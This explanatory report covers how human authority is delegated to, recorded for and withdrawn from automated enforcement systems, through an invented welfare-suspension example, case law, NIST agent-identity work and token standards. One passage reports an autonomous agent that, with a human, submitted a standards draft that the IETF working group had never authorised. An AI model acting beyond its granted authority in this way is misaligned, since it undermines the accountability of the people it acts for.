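# Human authority behind automated enforcement: how it is granted, recorded, withdrawn and answered for

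## What it takes for a machine's enforcement action to rest on human authority

Automated enforcement uses software to detect rule breaches, decide on responses and carry them out, with little or no human action in each case. Welfare agencies use it to hold back payments, traffic authorities to issue penalties, online platforms to block accounts, and companies to cut off other software on their networks. Such a system has the technical means to act, but its right to act must come from a person or office that holds the power to order the action, has passed some of that power to the system, can take it back, and can answer for what the system does with it. Lawyers, security engineers and standards bodies have each worked on parts of this relationship, often using different terms.

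### A suspended welfare payment

In an invented example, a statute gives the head of a welfare department the power to suspend payments to people who appear to have broken the eligibility rules. The head lets the compliance director run an enforcement system until 30 June. The system may suspend up to 500 payments a day, each of up to $2,000 and for up to 14 days. It delegates data matching to a second AI agent (a program that picks its own steps towards a goal, usually with a language model), which compares claimants' declarations with payroll records.

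On 3 March the matching agent finds wages that one claimant did not declare. The enforcement system detects a breach and decides to suspend her $1,240 payment for 14 days, though it could have sent a letter instead. It carries out the suspension by sending an instruction to the payment ledger. No member of staff looks at the case. The claimant wants to know who stopped her money, and by what right.

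"The compliance system" is a poor answer because it names the mechanism and leaves out the principal, meaning the person, office or institution on whose behalf and by whose right someone or something acts. The principals here are the head and, under the head, the director. In *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation (an industry body that develops standards for digital identity), Bucci and Lu hold that an automated system can exercise only the authority that a principal has granted. They distinguish authority from ability. The compliance system's login to the ledger might let it stop any payment indefinitely, even though it is authorized to stop only payments of up to $2,000, for up to 14 days. Human officials usually understand that being able to do something doesn't mean they are allowed to do it, but software designers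 have to build that distinction in. Bucci and Lu warn that where designers don't, systems act to the limits of what they can do.

Proving that an instruction came from the compliance system does not prove that the system had the right to send it, just as a genuine staff badge does not show that its wearer may sign cheques.

The head's permission to the director, and the director's to the system, are delegations, or grants of a right to act on the principal's behalf. Together they form a delegation chain. The person or body at the top, whose own authority everyone below takes as given, is the root of authority. Each grant has a scope, the limits on which actions it covers, on whom, up to what amount and until when. Authority should narrow, or at least never widen, as it passes down the chain, which the technical literature calls attenuation. If A₀ is the set of actions open to the head, A₁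 the set that the head grants to the director, A₂ the system's set and A₃ the matching agent's, the rule is A₃ ⊆ A₂ ⊆ A₁ ⊆ A₀. For example, the matching agent needs to read declarations and payroll records but does not need the right to suspend anybody.

The system can pass on a right to read payroll records only if it holds that right, and a power to suspend payments does not obviously include it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent research, makes the general point that a valid permission at one boundary does not establish permission at the next, so access to a document does not necessarily include authority to transmit it. If an outside company hosts the matching agent, reading a claimant's file and sending it to that company require two separate permissions.

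Limiting the scope of the grant also limits the damage. At 500 suspensions a day and $2,000 each, the machine can hold back at most $1 million of payments a day. Because every suspension ends within 14 days, no more than 7,000 payments, worth $14 million, can be on hold at once. These limits protect the public as a whole better than any one person, because unless the grant forbids a fresh suspension on day 15, the same claimant could go without money for months while every suspension stays within its limits.

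Software cannot weigh a memo from the department head as a colleague would, so engineers write grants of authority as tokens. A token is a piece of data, usually signed, that a system presents to show what it may do. The grantor signs it with a private key, which is a secret number, and publishes a matching public key. Anyone who has the public key can then check that the private key produced the signature and that nobody has altered the data since. Whatever the token's format, the signature proves only that a particular key signed particular data. The statutes and the department's records are where to check whether the key's holder had any power over welfare payments.

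An instruction to suspend a payment should pass through two more components before the ledger carries it out. The decision point checks whether the system's authority covers the instruction, including whether the payment is $2,000 or less, whether the suspension is within the day's limit of 500, and whether it is still June. The enforcement point then lets the instruction through or blocks it. "Enforcement" therefore has two senses here, since the system enforces benefit rules against claimants while the enforcement point enforces the head's limits against the system. Bucci and Lu add that when a check cannot be completed, for instance in a network outage, the default should be to refuse the action. Engineers call this failing closed, and in this department it means that claimants continue to be paid.

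### Five conditions for anchoring

Anchoring means binding a machine-executed action to an identifiable human authority, so that the action is theirs and others can hold them to it. An enforcement action counts as anchored here when all of these conditions hold:

1. An office had the power to order this kind of action. In the benefits case the statute gives that power to the department head.
2. That office made a real grant, which someone can produce and check. A general sense that the head "signed off on the IT project" does not count.
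3. The action fell within the grant. A 14-day suspension of $1,240 does, if the system had not already used up its 500 for the day.
4. The grant was in force at the moment of action. The same suspension on 1 July fails, and so does one on 3 March if the head withdrew the grant on 2 March.
5. Someone can answer for the action: explain it, reverse it if it was wrong, and bear the consequences.

The list is this report's synthesis. No statute or standard sets out the conditions in this form, although administrative law, the law of agency and computer security have each long covered some of them.

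The nearest published counterpart is *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems* by Bucci, Caballero and Karp, another Decentralized Identity Foundation draft. It describes five ways in which delegated authority fails even though every component works as its designers intended. It sets aside attackers who break in and focuses on systems that keep running after the reason for their authority has changed or gone. The table applies the five failure modes to the welfare department.

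| Authority not properly… | What goes wrong | In the benefits case | Condition that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| bounded | The grant is wider than the task needs, or widens on its way down the chain | The matching agent gets a copy of the system's own token, and with it the power to suspend | Action within the grant |
| attested | No verifiable record ties the action to its authorisation | The ledger shows a suspension and no trace of the grant behind it | Real grant; someone who can answer |
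| enforced | A check takes place when a session opens, or never, instead of at the moment of action | The system logs in on 30 June and goes on suspending payments on 1 July | Grant in force; action within the grant |
| authenticated | An impostor passes as the delegate, or proof of identity passes for proof of continuing authority | A thief with the system's key suspends payments in its name | Real grant |
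| interpreted | The action fits the words of the grant and defeats its purpose | The system suspends the same claimant again every 15 days | Action within the grant, read by its purpose |

The conditions and the five failure modes do not fully match. Misinterpretation has no condition of its own, because whether renewed suspensions fall "within" the head's grant depends on how the grant is read, and a decision point that checks only amounts and dates will pass all of them. None of the failure modes covers an office that never had the power, because the threat model starts from a principal who has authority to give and traces its delegation from there. If the statute had given the power of suspension to a tribunal and not to the department head, the head's grant could be well bounded, fully recorded and checked at every step, and each suspension would still lack authority. Bucci and Lu discuss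 sources of authority (a role, a contract, a statute, a parent's relationship to a child), but as background to delegation.

Two of the threat model's arguments apply directly here. First, banning delegation outright backfires, because delegates who cannot pass on a small part of their authority tend to share their credentials instead, which passes on all of it. A director who forbade the compliance system to delegate might well end up with a matching agent that uses the system's own login. Second, time makes each of the five failures worse, because a grant that was sound when issued can become outdated before anyone uses it. Bucci and colleagues argue this from principle and individual examples, and the foundation has not ratified the document, so it is better evidence of how authority can fail than of how often it does.

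### Neighbouring ideas

Human authority is different from having a human in the loop, a person who approves each action before it happens, though people often confuse the two. Suppose a grant of authority runs out on 30 June, and a clerk with no power to renew it approves 500 suspensions a day throughout July. All of those suspensions lack authority, even though a person approved each one. The suspension of 3 March had no human in the loop but can still meet all five conditions.

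Reliably identifying an agent also does not show that its action was authorised. Bucci and colleagues describe a real case in which an autonomous agent and a human together wrote a draft on delegated authority for the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body behind many internet standards. They submitted it through an open route on the code-sharing site GitHub. The records showed a valid contributor, but the working group had never authorised the submission, and no component compared the two facts.

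Whether a model behaves well is separate from whether its action rests on human authority. If the compliance system correctly spots a fraud and stops a $2,600 payment, the department has still acted without authority. If the matching agent confuses two people with the same name and the system suspends the wrong person's $900 payment, the suspension is mistaken but rests on human authority, so the claimant has someone to complain to.

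Legal liability can also exist without authority. Suppose that a week after the head withdrew the grant of authority, a faulty update makes the system suspend 40 payments. A court might well order the department to compensate the claimants because it chose and ran the system, even though nobody with the power to order those suspensions had done so. Some legislatures link liability and authority more closely through "deemed decisions", where a statute treats a machine's decision as that of a named office-holder.

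### NIST's question and its follow-up

In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked the public how an agent can prove its authority to perform a specific action, and how to handle delegation when it acts on someone's behalf. The questions appear in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper for NIST's cybersecurity centre. The paper also asks how to limit an agent to the rights it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions in advance. On auditing, it asks how to ensure non-repudiation, meaning records that stop a responsible party from credibly denying an action, and "binding back to human authorization". One of its proposed use cases is an agent that analyses security information and then takes or recommends security actions, which is effectively an enforcement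 system.

Someone may already have the answer to a question NIST asks in a consultation. The concept paper also listed existing identity and access standards and proposed to demonstrate how they apply to agents inside an organisation, leaving out agents from untrusted outside sources. NIST took comments until 2 April. Two industry coalitions asked for a clear distinction between human intent and agent execution, and for delegation records that auditors can review, according to Kotz's summary of their submission in *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*.

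NIST's fullest discussion since then is Fisher and Galluzzo's *Back to the Future* (27 August 2026), which draws on those comments to describe what organisations are getting wrong. Many people give an agent their own passwords. If the compliance system ran under the director's login, the log would show the director suspending hundreds of payments a day, and nobody could tell her own acts from the machine's. Fisher and Galluzzo want each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and entitlements, tied to the identity of whoever operates it. They warn that a bearer token works for anyone who gets hold of it. They also doubt that more human approvals are the cure, since people who face constant requests learn to click "allow" without thinking, which undermines the accountability that approval was meant to provide. They expect solutions to grow out of established identity practice, and think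 many uses inside organisations can rely on existing protocols. Consumer uses are harder, because a business may struggle to tell a customer from the customer's agent.

On 15 September NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), published on 27 October, sets out ten principles for systems that manage agents' identities. (Newer NIST documents write "SI", for super intelligence, where the February paper wrote "AI", following a September executive order.) According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the tenets call for minimal, temporary and revocable access, human involvement when the stakes rise, a tamper-evident record that the agent cannot alter, and a way to trace every agent to whoever launched it. This traceability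 would help the welfare department but would not be enough, because the person who launched the compliance system may be an engineer with no authority over anyone's benefits.

NIST acknowledges that present standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet, Biometric Update reported. It plans to address this with a practice guide that includes example systems from its own laboratory. The 10 November listing for a conference talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), counted more than 600 formal responses to the concept paper and still described the demonstration project as planned. NIST has also identified weaknesses in how authority is withdrawn. Its report on a May workshop with more than 400 participants, covered in ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, named credential revocation, and containment based on what an agent is authorised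 to do, as areas that need more attention.

Researchers still disagree about how much is missing. Fisher and Galluzzo attribute most of the problem to organisations neglecting good practices they already know. Bucci and colleagues agree that the existing protocols are the right foundation, but maintain that no current standard defines what a system must check when it acts for someone, what information that check needs, or what should happen if the check fails. Zhou and Zhang think the difficulty lies in how the mechanisms connect. Each mechanism in their survey rests on its own assumptions, and a limit that one component enforces can lose its meaning when the work passes to another, as it does when the compliance system passes a claimant's file to the matching agent.

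## When the law treats a machine's decision as an official's own

The welfare statute in the invented example gives the head of the department the power to suspend payments. On 3 March a program suspended one. If the claimant goes to court, the department's lawyers will have to explain how the program's decision counts as an exercise of the head's power. The head's general responsibility for the department won't be enough. When a statute gives a power to one office, a suspension by anyone or anything else has no legal basis unless another rule connects it to that office, and the oldest such rules concern decisions made by people.

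### Officials who act as the minister

Office-holders cannot exercise all their powers in person, so they usually delegate some of them. A statute lets the office-holder pass a power, normally in writing, to someone else, who then exercises it. Without such permission, the holder of a statutory power generally may not delegate it. In August 2026, Australia's parliament allowed the power to make and revoke orders banning unsafe disability service providers to be delegated to experienced staff of the regulator, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026). The staff must hold a grade called Executive Level 2, so a banned provider who doubts an order can check whether the person who made it held that grade.

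British officials can often use a minister's powers without formal delegation because of a wartime case, *Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works* (1943). The commissioners had requisitioned Carltona's food factory in a letter signed by an assistant secretary, a civil servant, and the company argued that they had never considered the matter themselves. The Court of Appeal rejected the argument. Lord Greene reasoned that ministers have too many functions to attend to in person, so responsible officials normally carry them out, and constitutionally an official's decision is the minister's own. The official exercises the power as the minister, rather than receiving it as a delegate would. The minister answers to Parliament, including for giving an important matter to someone too junior to handle it.

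Some powers fall outside this principle. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court quashed Gerry Adams's convictions for trying to escape from internment in Northern Ireland in the 1970s. A junior minister had made the order that detained him, but the court held that Parliament had meant the Secretary of State to consider such orders personally.

*Carltona* may not allow a program to take the assistant secretary's place. Lord Greene's reasoning depended on officials with enough experience and seniority for the task, and a program has no rank and no career to lose. A department might still argue that its software, like its clerks, works under the authority of the minister, who answers to Parliament for both. In social security, the UK Parliament settled the point by statute. Section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 allows an officer to make the Secretary of State's decisions and, separately, allows "a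 computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible" to make them. That may have been mere caution, but it suggests that the drafters did not want to rely on *Carltona* for machines.

### A letter that nobody read

The best-known judicial argument about machines and official decisions arose from a form letter, in the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). In November 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office $1,156,787.72, about $821,000 in tax and about $335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to cancel ("remit") all the interest.

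The power to do so belonged to the Commissioner of Taxation, who had delegated it to a Deputy Commissioner. An officer in Hobart, Mr Celantano, had authority to exercise it in the Deputy Commissioner's name, although he wrongly believed that he needed a senior colleague's approval to remit more than $75,000.

After speaking to Pintarich and his accountant, Celantano entered some details into a computer template. The system produced a letter with the Deputy Commissioner's signature block and sent it from another location. The letter offered to accept a lump sum of $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, which it said included an estimated interest charge. Celantano had not read the letter. He later testified that the sentence about interest should not have been there and that he could not explain how it got in.

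Pintarich borrowed money from his bank, which had seen the letter, and on the last permitted day paid the full sum, roughly $318,000 less than the November balance. In May 2016 the Deputy Commissioner made a fresh decision and cancelled only a very small part of the interest. Pintarich argued that the tax office had already used its power in December 2014 and could not use it again. Both sides accepted that he would win if the letter recorded a real decision.

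All three appeal judges thought that the letter, on its natural reading, settled the whole debt, but two of them, Moshinsky and Derrington, ruled against Pintarich. They held that a decision to remit interest needs both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion, a test they took from an earlier judge's description of how a refugee tribunal makes decisions. Celantano had reached a conclusion about when Pintarich could pay but not about cancelling the interest, and nobody else had considered the request, so only the second element was present. The majority admitted that the result might look unfair and might make official letters less reliable, but thought such cases would be rare.

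Justice Kerr dissented. He would have asked whether the conduct fell within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand it as a decision. Celantano was doing his job on a file that his office had given him and over which he had full authority. Kerr saw the case as no different from one in which Celantano had dictated a letter, received a garbled version from the typist and signed it unread. Kerr objected in particular to letting an agency disown its letter with evidence of what its officer had been thinking.

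He also thought that the description of a decision as a mental process followed by an act was "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past". He pointed out that government departments already made bulk decisions by computer, and that at least one statute, the Business Names Registration Act 2011, expressly allowed it. For this reason, he also doubted that cases like this one would stay rare.

### The same two tests without an officer

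In *Pintarich* there was at least a person at the keyboard. On 3 March there was none, and neither judgment deals comfortably with that.

On the majority's test, taken literally, nobody reached a conclusion about the claimant, so the head of the department made no decision to suspend her payment. This might please her, since the department would then be holding $1,240 without having exercised any power to do so. But the test would hurt her if the system found in her favour and paid her six months of arrears, because the department could seek the money back a year later on the ground that no official had approved the payment. Pintarich lost on very similar reasoning. A test that asks whether anybody thought about the case lets the department disown mistakes made in a claimant's favour, and the department holds most of the evidence about who thought what.

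The majority called their two elements a general statement that might not suit every issue, and they were not considering a scheme that Parliament had designed to run without people. A department could also argue that the mental process took place earlier, when its head approved the system's rules. But the majority looked for a conclusion on Pintarich's own application, and a head who approves a rule in January has not reached a conclusion about a claimant whose payroll record turns up in March.

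Under Kerr's test, the claimant has a decision to challenge, because the notice came through the department's ordinary channels and looked like a suspension, and she had no reason to suspect otherwise. The suspension may still be unlawful. Kerr was separating decisions, including bad ones that a court may set aside, from things that are not decisions at all, such as a dog catcher's tax demand. His reasoning also relied heavily on Celantano's authority, and without an officer who has that authority, the appearance of a notice is not enough. If the system carried on after its grant ran out on 30 June, the notices of 1 July would look exactly like those of the day before.

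So under the majority's approach there may be no decision behind an automated suspension, while under Kerr's there is one, but with no explanation of how a program came to hold the head's power. Parliaments have mostly avoided both problems through legislation.

### "Taken to be made"

Australia now has a fairly standard way to treat a system's decision as an official's own. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts the federal government's bills, explains it to departments in its *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (last updated March 2026). A system that makes an administrative decision under legislation, rather than just helping a person make one, needs express legislative authority. The provision must set out which actions the system may take and nominate a natural person, by position or title, who has ultimate responsibility. Drafters usually do this by stating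 that the system's decision is "taken to be made by" that person, typically the minister, the departmental secretary or the chief executive.

The result is a deemed decision. The guidance is not wholly consistent about whether that decision is always attributed to a human being. Its list of usual nominees also includes "the entity itself" where an agency has its own legal personality, which allows the agency to be sued but does not make it a natural person.

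Deeming is older than automation and can happen without a machine. Under the disability amendments of August 2026, if the agency fails to decide a request for a plan reassessment within 90 days, the law treats the request as refused, even though no official refused it. Parliament did this so that the applicant would have a decision to appeal.

The device works in much the same way for computers. Section 6A of Australia's Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 lets the departmental secretary arrange for programs to make decisions, and treats each one as the secretary's. A claimant under such a law can seek review without first proving that anybody considered her case. She has a decision made by a named office, and the same rights of appeal as if the secretary had made it personally. Nor can the department easily escape a decision in her favour by saying that no official had thought about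 it. A provision that covered the tax office's letters and the remission power might well have changed the result for Pintarich.

A deeming provision treats a program's decision as the secretary's own, even though the secretary did not consider the case. Where a statute says that the secretary may suspend a payment if "satisfied" of some fact, the provision attributes that satisfaction to someone who had no view on the matter. This is harmless enough when the question is whether a form arrived by Friday, but more troubling when the question calls for judgement, because legislators presumably gave that judgement to a senior official so that the official would exercise it.

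The OPC guidance reflects this worry. Departments must get advice from the Attorney-General's Department before asking for a provision that automates discretion or evaluative judgement, such as deciding whether somebody is a fit and proper person or has made reasonable efforts. Senate committees will also ask whether the system might apply fixed criteria to decisions that should depend on the individual case. Administrative lawyers call this fettering a discretion.

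### The Australian disability insurance law

Australia's parliament has gone further than its drafters' typical examples. The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) funds support for people with permanent and significant disability. A government bill introduced in May 2026 let the chief executive of the agency that runs it use computer programs for administrative action, including exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement or forming a state of mind.

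Parliament passed the bill on 19 August 2026 and the Governor-General signed it the next day, according to the scheme's website, NDIS (2026). The Federal Register of Legislation's entry for the *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act* (2026) lists it as Act No. 66 of 2026, in force. The automation provisions were to start on 27 August, the seventh day after the signature. The only amendment on automation was made in the House of Representatives on 1 July. It requires the chief executive to publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start, as the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) explains. The Senate's last round of amendments, on 18 August, dealt with fraud, debt recovery and access to the scheme, and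 the department's summary of them lists nothing on automation.

The Parliament of Australia's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) gives the fullest account of how the provisions work, describing the bill as it left the House. The chief executive must make a written arrangement for each use of a program, and the law then treats the program's action "for all purposes" as the chief executive's own. Four sections of the scheme's governing Act, including one the bill inserts, are open to automation from the outset. Three concern claims and payments, which run at about 660,000 claims a day. The fourth concerns the contents of participants' plans, where the stated use is to sort supports into groups. The minister can add more sections later by an instrument that Parliament may disallow. The government left out the sections on budgets under the new planning system because it had not settled whether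 or how a program should be involved.

Before automating any decision that involves discretion, judgement or a state of mind, the chief executive must make a "standard operating procedure instrument", a public document that lists circumstances and the result that must always follow from each. It might require a yes whenever A, B, C or D is present and a no whenever E, F, G or H is. Every other case goes to a human. The chief executive must be satisfied that a program can detect the listed circumstances objectively, and that the results are consistent with how the chief executive would decide. The memorandum's example is a claim for cheap equipment that is on an approved list and fits the participant's plan.

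The government argues that this leaves true discretion to people. The argument is stronger than it may seem, because legislation often describes a mechanical check as a state of mind. For example, the agency may pay a claim only if the chief executive is "satisfied" that the right person made it, on the right form and in time. A strict ban on automating states of mind would prevent a computer from comparing two dates to check that the claim was on time.

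Critics focused on the breadth of the power. Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026) wrote to the Senate committee that examined the bill, on behalf of the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney. Their submission, *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, cited a count of 46 provisions, as of 2024, that let computers make decisions under Australian federal Acts. As far as they knew, none had expressly extended to discretionary decisions. They recommended that Parliament generally forbid the automation of discretion and evaluative judgement, except where it clearly benefits the person affected. They also recommended removing the minister's power to add sections, but Parliament kept both powers.

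The Act treats every automated decision as the chief executive's own, except when determining who may review it. An existing rule prevents officials from reviewing decisions they took part in. That rule would stop the chief executive from reviewing any automated decision, even though the chief executive took no actual part in making it, so the new provisions exempt these decisions from the rule.

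The chief executive can also replace an automated action that is "not correct or preferable", and can backdate the replacement to the day of the original. This power is among those the chief executive may not delegate, a restriction the memorandum presents as the highest level of accountability. Brennan and colleagues wanted ordinary officers to have the power, and the volume of claims supports their view. If only one claim in 10,000 went wrong, the chief executive would have 66 a day to correct, on top of running the agency. Participants can still use their existing rights of review under the Act, and other staff can conduct those reviews, but the Act creates no right of merits review where none existed.

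The chief executive must take all reasonable steps to ensure that a program does only what the chief executive could lawfully do, but failing to take them does not by itself invalidate the program's action. Neither does failing to tell somebody that a computer took the action. The government's reason is that doubt over thousands of daily payments would disrupt people's support, and it adds that the courts can still review each action. That is fair, since a payment the chief executive had no power to make is still unlawful when a program makes it. But the participant has to find the legal error in the individual decision, and cannot win simply by showing that nobody tested the software.

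The deeming covers only action "under an arrangement". This matters for the conditions of anchoring, because a program that acted outside the chief executive's written arrangement would presumably lose the statute's protection and its output would be judged under *Pintarich*. Yet the arrangement is an internal document with no prescribed form. The memorandum expects it to name the provisions and the class of officials who ordinarily do the work. The public gets a website statement listing the provisions and, where judgement is involved, the operating procedures.

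### The general framework that has not arrived

Most of these protections belong to one scheme. A general law for automated decisions across the federal government has been pending since 2023, when the royal commission on Robodebt, the unlawful automated debt recovery program, recommended that the government consider one. The Attorney-General's Department consulted on the idea in late 2024 and early 2025. In September 2026 a spokesperson for Attorney-General Michelle Rowland said the department was "continuing to consult widely" (*Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care*, Kyabram Free Press).

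Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill on 7 September. It would require transparency about where agencies use automation, human oversight and override for high-risk decisions, and a fast right of review, according to Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026). According to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), a machine-written summary on a parliamentary tracking site, the bill would also generally prevent agencies from automating discretionary judgements, with exceptions. That restriction would be close to the opposite of what Parliament chose for disability insurance three weeks earlier.

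According to the Kyabram Free Press, the government was unlikely to support Chaney. Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* (2026) reported that by 5 November the department had not said when it would publish a draft framework, and that her bill remained before the House. A person's right to challenge a deemed decision depends partly on knowing that it was made. The Kyabram Free Press reported that at least 23 federal agencies were using automated decision-making, and the information commissioner's office found in January that only four of them explicitly said so on their websites.

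### What a camera company may do

Florida's traffic law, by contrast, lets machines and contractors do much of the work but reserves one step for a human officer. The state's courts have disagreed about how much that step must involve.

Under the statute at issue in *City of Hollywood v. Arem* (2014), a trained traffic infraction enforcement officer may issue a citation to the owner of a car photographed by a red-light camera, and an authorised employee or agent may review the camera's information first. The city had hired a company to run its cameras. The company's staff screened the images and forwarded those that seemed to show violations to an officer, who looked at each one and clicked "accept" or rejected it. If the officer accepted, the company's system produced a notice. If the owner then did not pay, the system produced a citation bearing the officer's electronic signature and badge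 number, which the company sent to the owner and the court.

The Fourth District Court of Appeal threw out Eric Arem's citation. In the court's view, the company decided which cases the officer would see, created the citation and issued it, while the officer did little more than accept its decisions. The city had handed police power to a private business, which the statute did not allow.

Four years later, in *Jimenez v. State* (2018), the Florida Supreme Court disapproved this ruling. The city of Aventura had used the same company in a broadly similar way. The court held that a city may pay a contractor to review and sort images under the city's written guidelines, as long as a trained officer then decides whether there is probable cause and whether to issue a citation. Once the officer has decided, the contractor may print and post the paperwork.

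The two courts considered largely the same division of labour but disagreed about which part of it was the decision. The Supreme Court's answer can be applied to software. A program could sort the images, fill in the form, reproduce the officer's signature and send the result, because none of those steps settles whether a driver broke the law. The sorting also does limited harm to drivers, since an image that the contractor discards leads to no penalty. But unlike the Australian provisions, the ruling does not support a system that issues citations by itself and treats them as the officer's. It also does not clearly cover an AI model that ranks images by unwritten criteria, because the city's guidelines helped keep the contractor's role subordinate. Whether an officer who clicks "accept" hundreds of times a day is really deciding is a separate question about the quality of approval.

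### The president's signature

An American dispute over the autopen, a machine that reproduces a person's signature with a real pen, involves the same distinction between a decision and the mechanical acts around it.

In July 2005 the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, considered whether a president could sign a bill with an autopen, a machine that reproduces a signature. The Constitution says of a president who receives a bill, "If he approve he shall sign it." The office concluded that the president need not perform the physical act and may direct a subordinate to operate the autopen. It relied on an old common-law understanding that people sign a document when they direct somebody else to put their signature on it. The opinion stated that it was not suggesting the president could delegate the decision to approve the bill. Barack Obama used the method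 in May 2011 to sign an extension of surveillance powers while he was in France.

The question became political in March 2025, when Donald Trump declared void the pardons that Joe Biden had given to members of the congressional committee on the attack of 6 January 2021. Trump said that an autopen had signed them and that Biden knew nothing about them. In June he ordered an investigation. Biden answered that he had made the decisions himself and called any suggestion otherwise "ridiculous and false". In October the Republican majority on the House Oversight Committee reported that it considered autopen actions void unless a written record from the time traced them to Biden's own consent. The committee's Democrats replied that the former aides who testified had said that Biden made his own decisions. In November Trump announced that he was cancelling everything Biden had signed by autopen.

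Under the 2005 opinion's reasoning, only Trump's second reason could matter. If Biden made the decisions, the use of a machine is irrelevant. If his staff made them, a handwritten signature would be only somewhat better evidence that he had. The argument matters mainly for pardons, because a new president can revoke a predecessor's executive orders anyway but cannot take back a valid pardon.

The evidence is less clear-cut. Biden told the *New York Times* in July 2025 that he had made every clemency decision. He and his aides also said that he had approved the criteria, not each name, for the large batches of commutations near the end of his term. One former aide said that the lists changed slightly afterwards, as the prison service sent in new information, and that staff ran the final version through the autopen without going back to Biden. His critics see this as staff exercising a power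 that belongs to the president alone, while his defenders see assistants carrying out a decision he had made. The welfare department would face much the same argument about its head, who approved limits and rules but never saw the claimant's name.

In *Rosemond v. Hudgins* (2024), a US federal appeals court said that a president can grant clemency without putting it in writing. The prisoner, James Rosemond, claimed that Trump had commuted his life sentence during a telephone call in December 2020, but he lost because the court found that the evidence did not show that Trump had done so.

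## Writing a grant of authority that a machine can check

A court can hear witnesses about what a president said on the telephone, but the decision point in front of the welfare department's payment ledger has only the data that arrives with each instruction and the rules engineers gave it beforehand. Before it can accept the suspension of 3 March as the head's own, it needs the head's grant in a form that a program can read, and a way to decide when a message signed with a particular key may be treated as the head's order.

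### The logic of "speaks for"

Lampson, Abadi and colleagues at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation wanted a server to be able to tell who was responsible for a request that had passed through several machines. *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (1992) sets out the way of reasoning they developed to solve this problem.

In their theory principals make statements, and a principal can be a person, a machine, a role or a cryptographic key. "A says s" means that principal A makes the statement s. "A speaks for B", written A ⇒ B, means that when A says something, others can believe that B says it too:

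If A ⇒ B and A says s, then B says s.

A second rule, the handoff rule, lets principals create these relations themselves:

If A says (B ⇒ A), then B ⇒ A.

In its full form, "A speaks for B" lets A order anything B could order. Lampson and colleagues mention a weaker version that covers only certain statements, and the department needs that one. Let T be the set of suspensions of up to $2,000, for up to 14 days, ordered by 30 June. The decision point can then derive its decision as follows.

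1. Engineers have installed three facts: the head's key speaks for the head, the director's key for the director, and the system's key for the compliance system.
2. The head's key signed "the director speaks for the head about T". The key speaks for the head, so the head says this, and by handoff it is true.
3. The director's key signed "the compliance system speaks for the director about T". The same reasoning makes this true.
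4. The system's key signed "suspend this $1,240 payment for 14 days", which belongs to T. So the system says it, therefore the director says it, therefore the head says it.
5. The ledger's access list allows the head to suspend payments, so the instruction goes through.

At step 4 the head "says" something about a claimant whose name the head has never heard. Lampson and colleagues acknowledged that their formula means only that others can proceed as though A had uttered s, since A may be absent and may never have seen s. Australian drafters do much the same with "taken to be made by", although there Parliament, rather than the grantor's signature, creates the fiction.

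The logic and administrative law differ on handoff. Lampson and colleagues justify the rule by pointing out that B could ask A to say s each time, with the same result, provided that A is competent and accessible. That is reasonable for files on a server but much less so for a statutory power, because the legislature may have wanted the head to be asked each time. A lawyer would therefore add a premise at step 2, that the statute lets the head delegate to someone in the director's position, and another at step 3, that the director may pass the power on to a program. The logic cannot supply either premise, so somebody has to check the statute before the engineers install anything.

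The derivation also drops the machine, so by step 5 only the head appears. Lampson and colleagues had another operator for this, "B for A", which means B acting on A's behalf. It requires one statement in which A delegates and another in which B accepts, because both contribute to what follows. The ledger's access list can then admit "the compliance system for the director" but refuse the compliance system on its own, and the log keeps both names. NIST's August 2026 complaint about agents that run under their owners' passwords concerns this distinction between agent and owner, which security researchers had formalised 34 years earlier.

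### Tokens from a central server

OAuth 2.0 is the framework behind the screens that ask whether an app may see your calendar. A central program, the authorization server, asks the account's owner for consent and issues a token to the app, which presents the token to the service that holds the data. In the department, the director would log in and consent, and the server would issue a token to the compliance system. The ledger accepts the server's signature and needs no key for the director, so the record of the director's consent is a statement signed by the server.

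A basic OAuth token describes its scope in short labels such as "payments.suspend" and has no standard field to show that one party is acting for another. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, 2020), the standard for swapping one token for another, added that field and distinguished impersonation from delegation. In impersonation, the compliance system gets a token that makes it indistinguishable from the director. In delegation, it keeps its own identity and is explicitly shown to represent her.

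To get a delegation token, the compliance system sends the server two tokens, one for the director and one for itself. The new token has the director as its subject and the compliance system in a field named "act", for actor. The director's original token can include another field, "may_act", that lists who may act for her, and the server can check it before issuing the new token. If the request contains only the director's token, the server can issue only an impersonation token.

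For longer chains, one "act" field goes inside another. If the compliance system passes work to the matching agent, the newest token names the agent as the current actor, with the compliance system nested inside as an earlier one. But Jones requires whoever receives the token to base access decisions only on its main fields and the current actor. Earlier actors are "informational only". If the request had passed through a contractor that the department dismissed in February, the ledger would receive the contractor's name but would have to ignore it when deciding whether to allow access.

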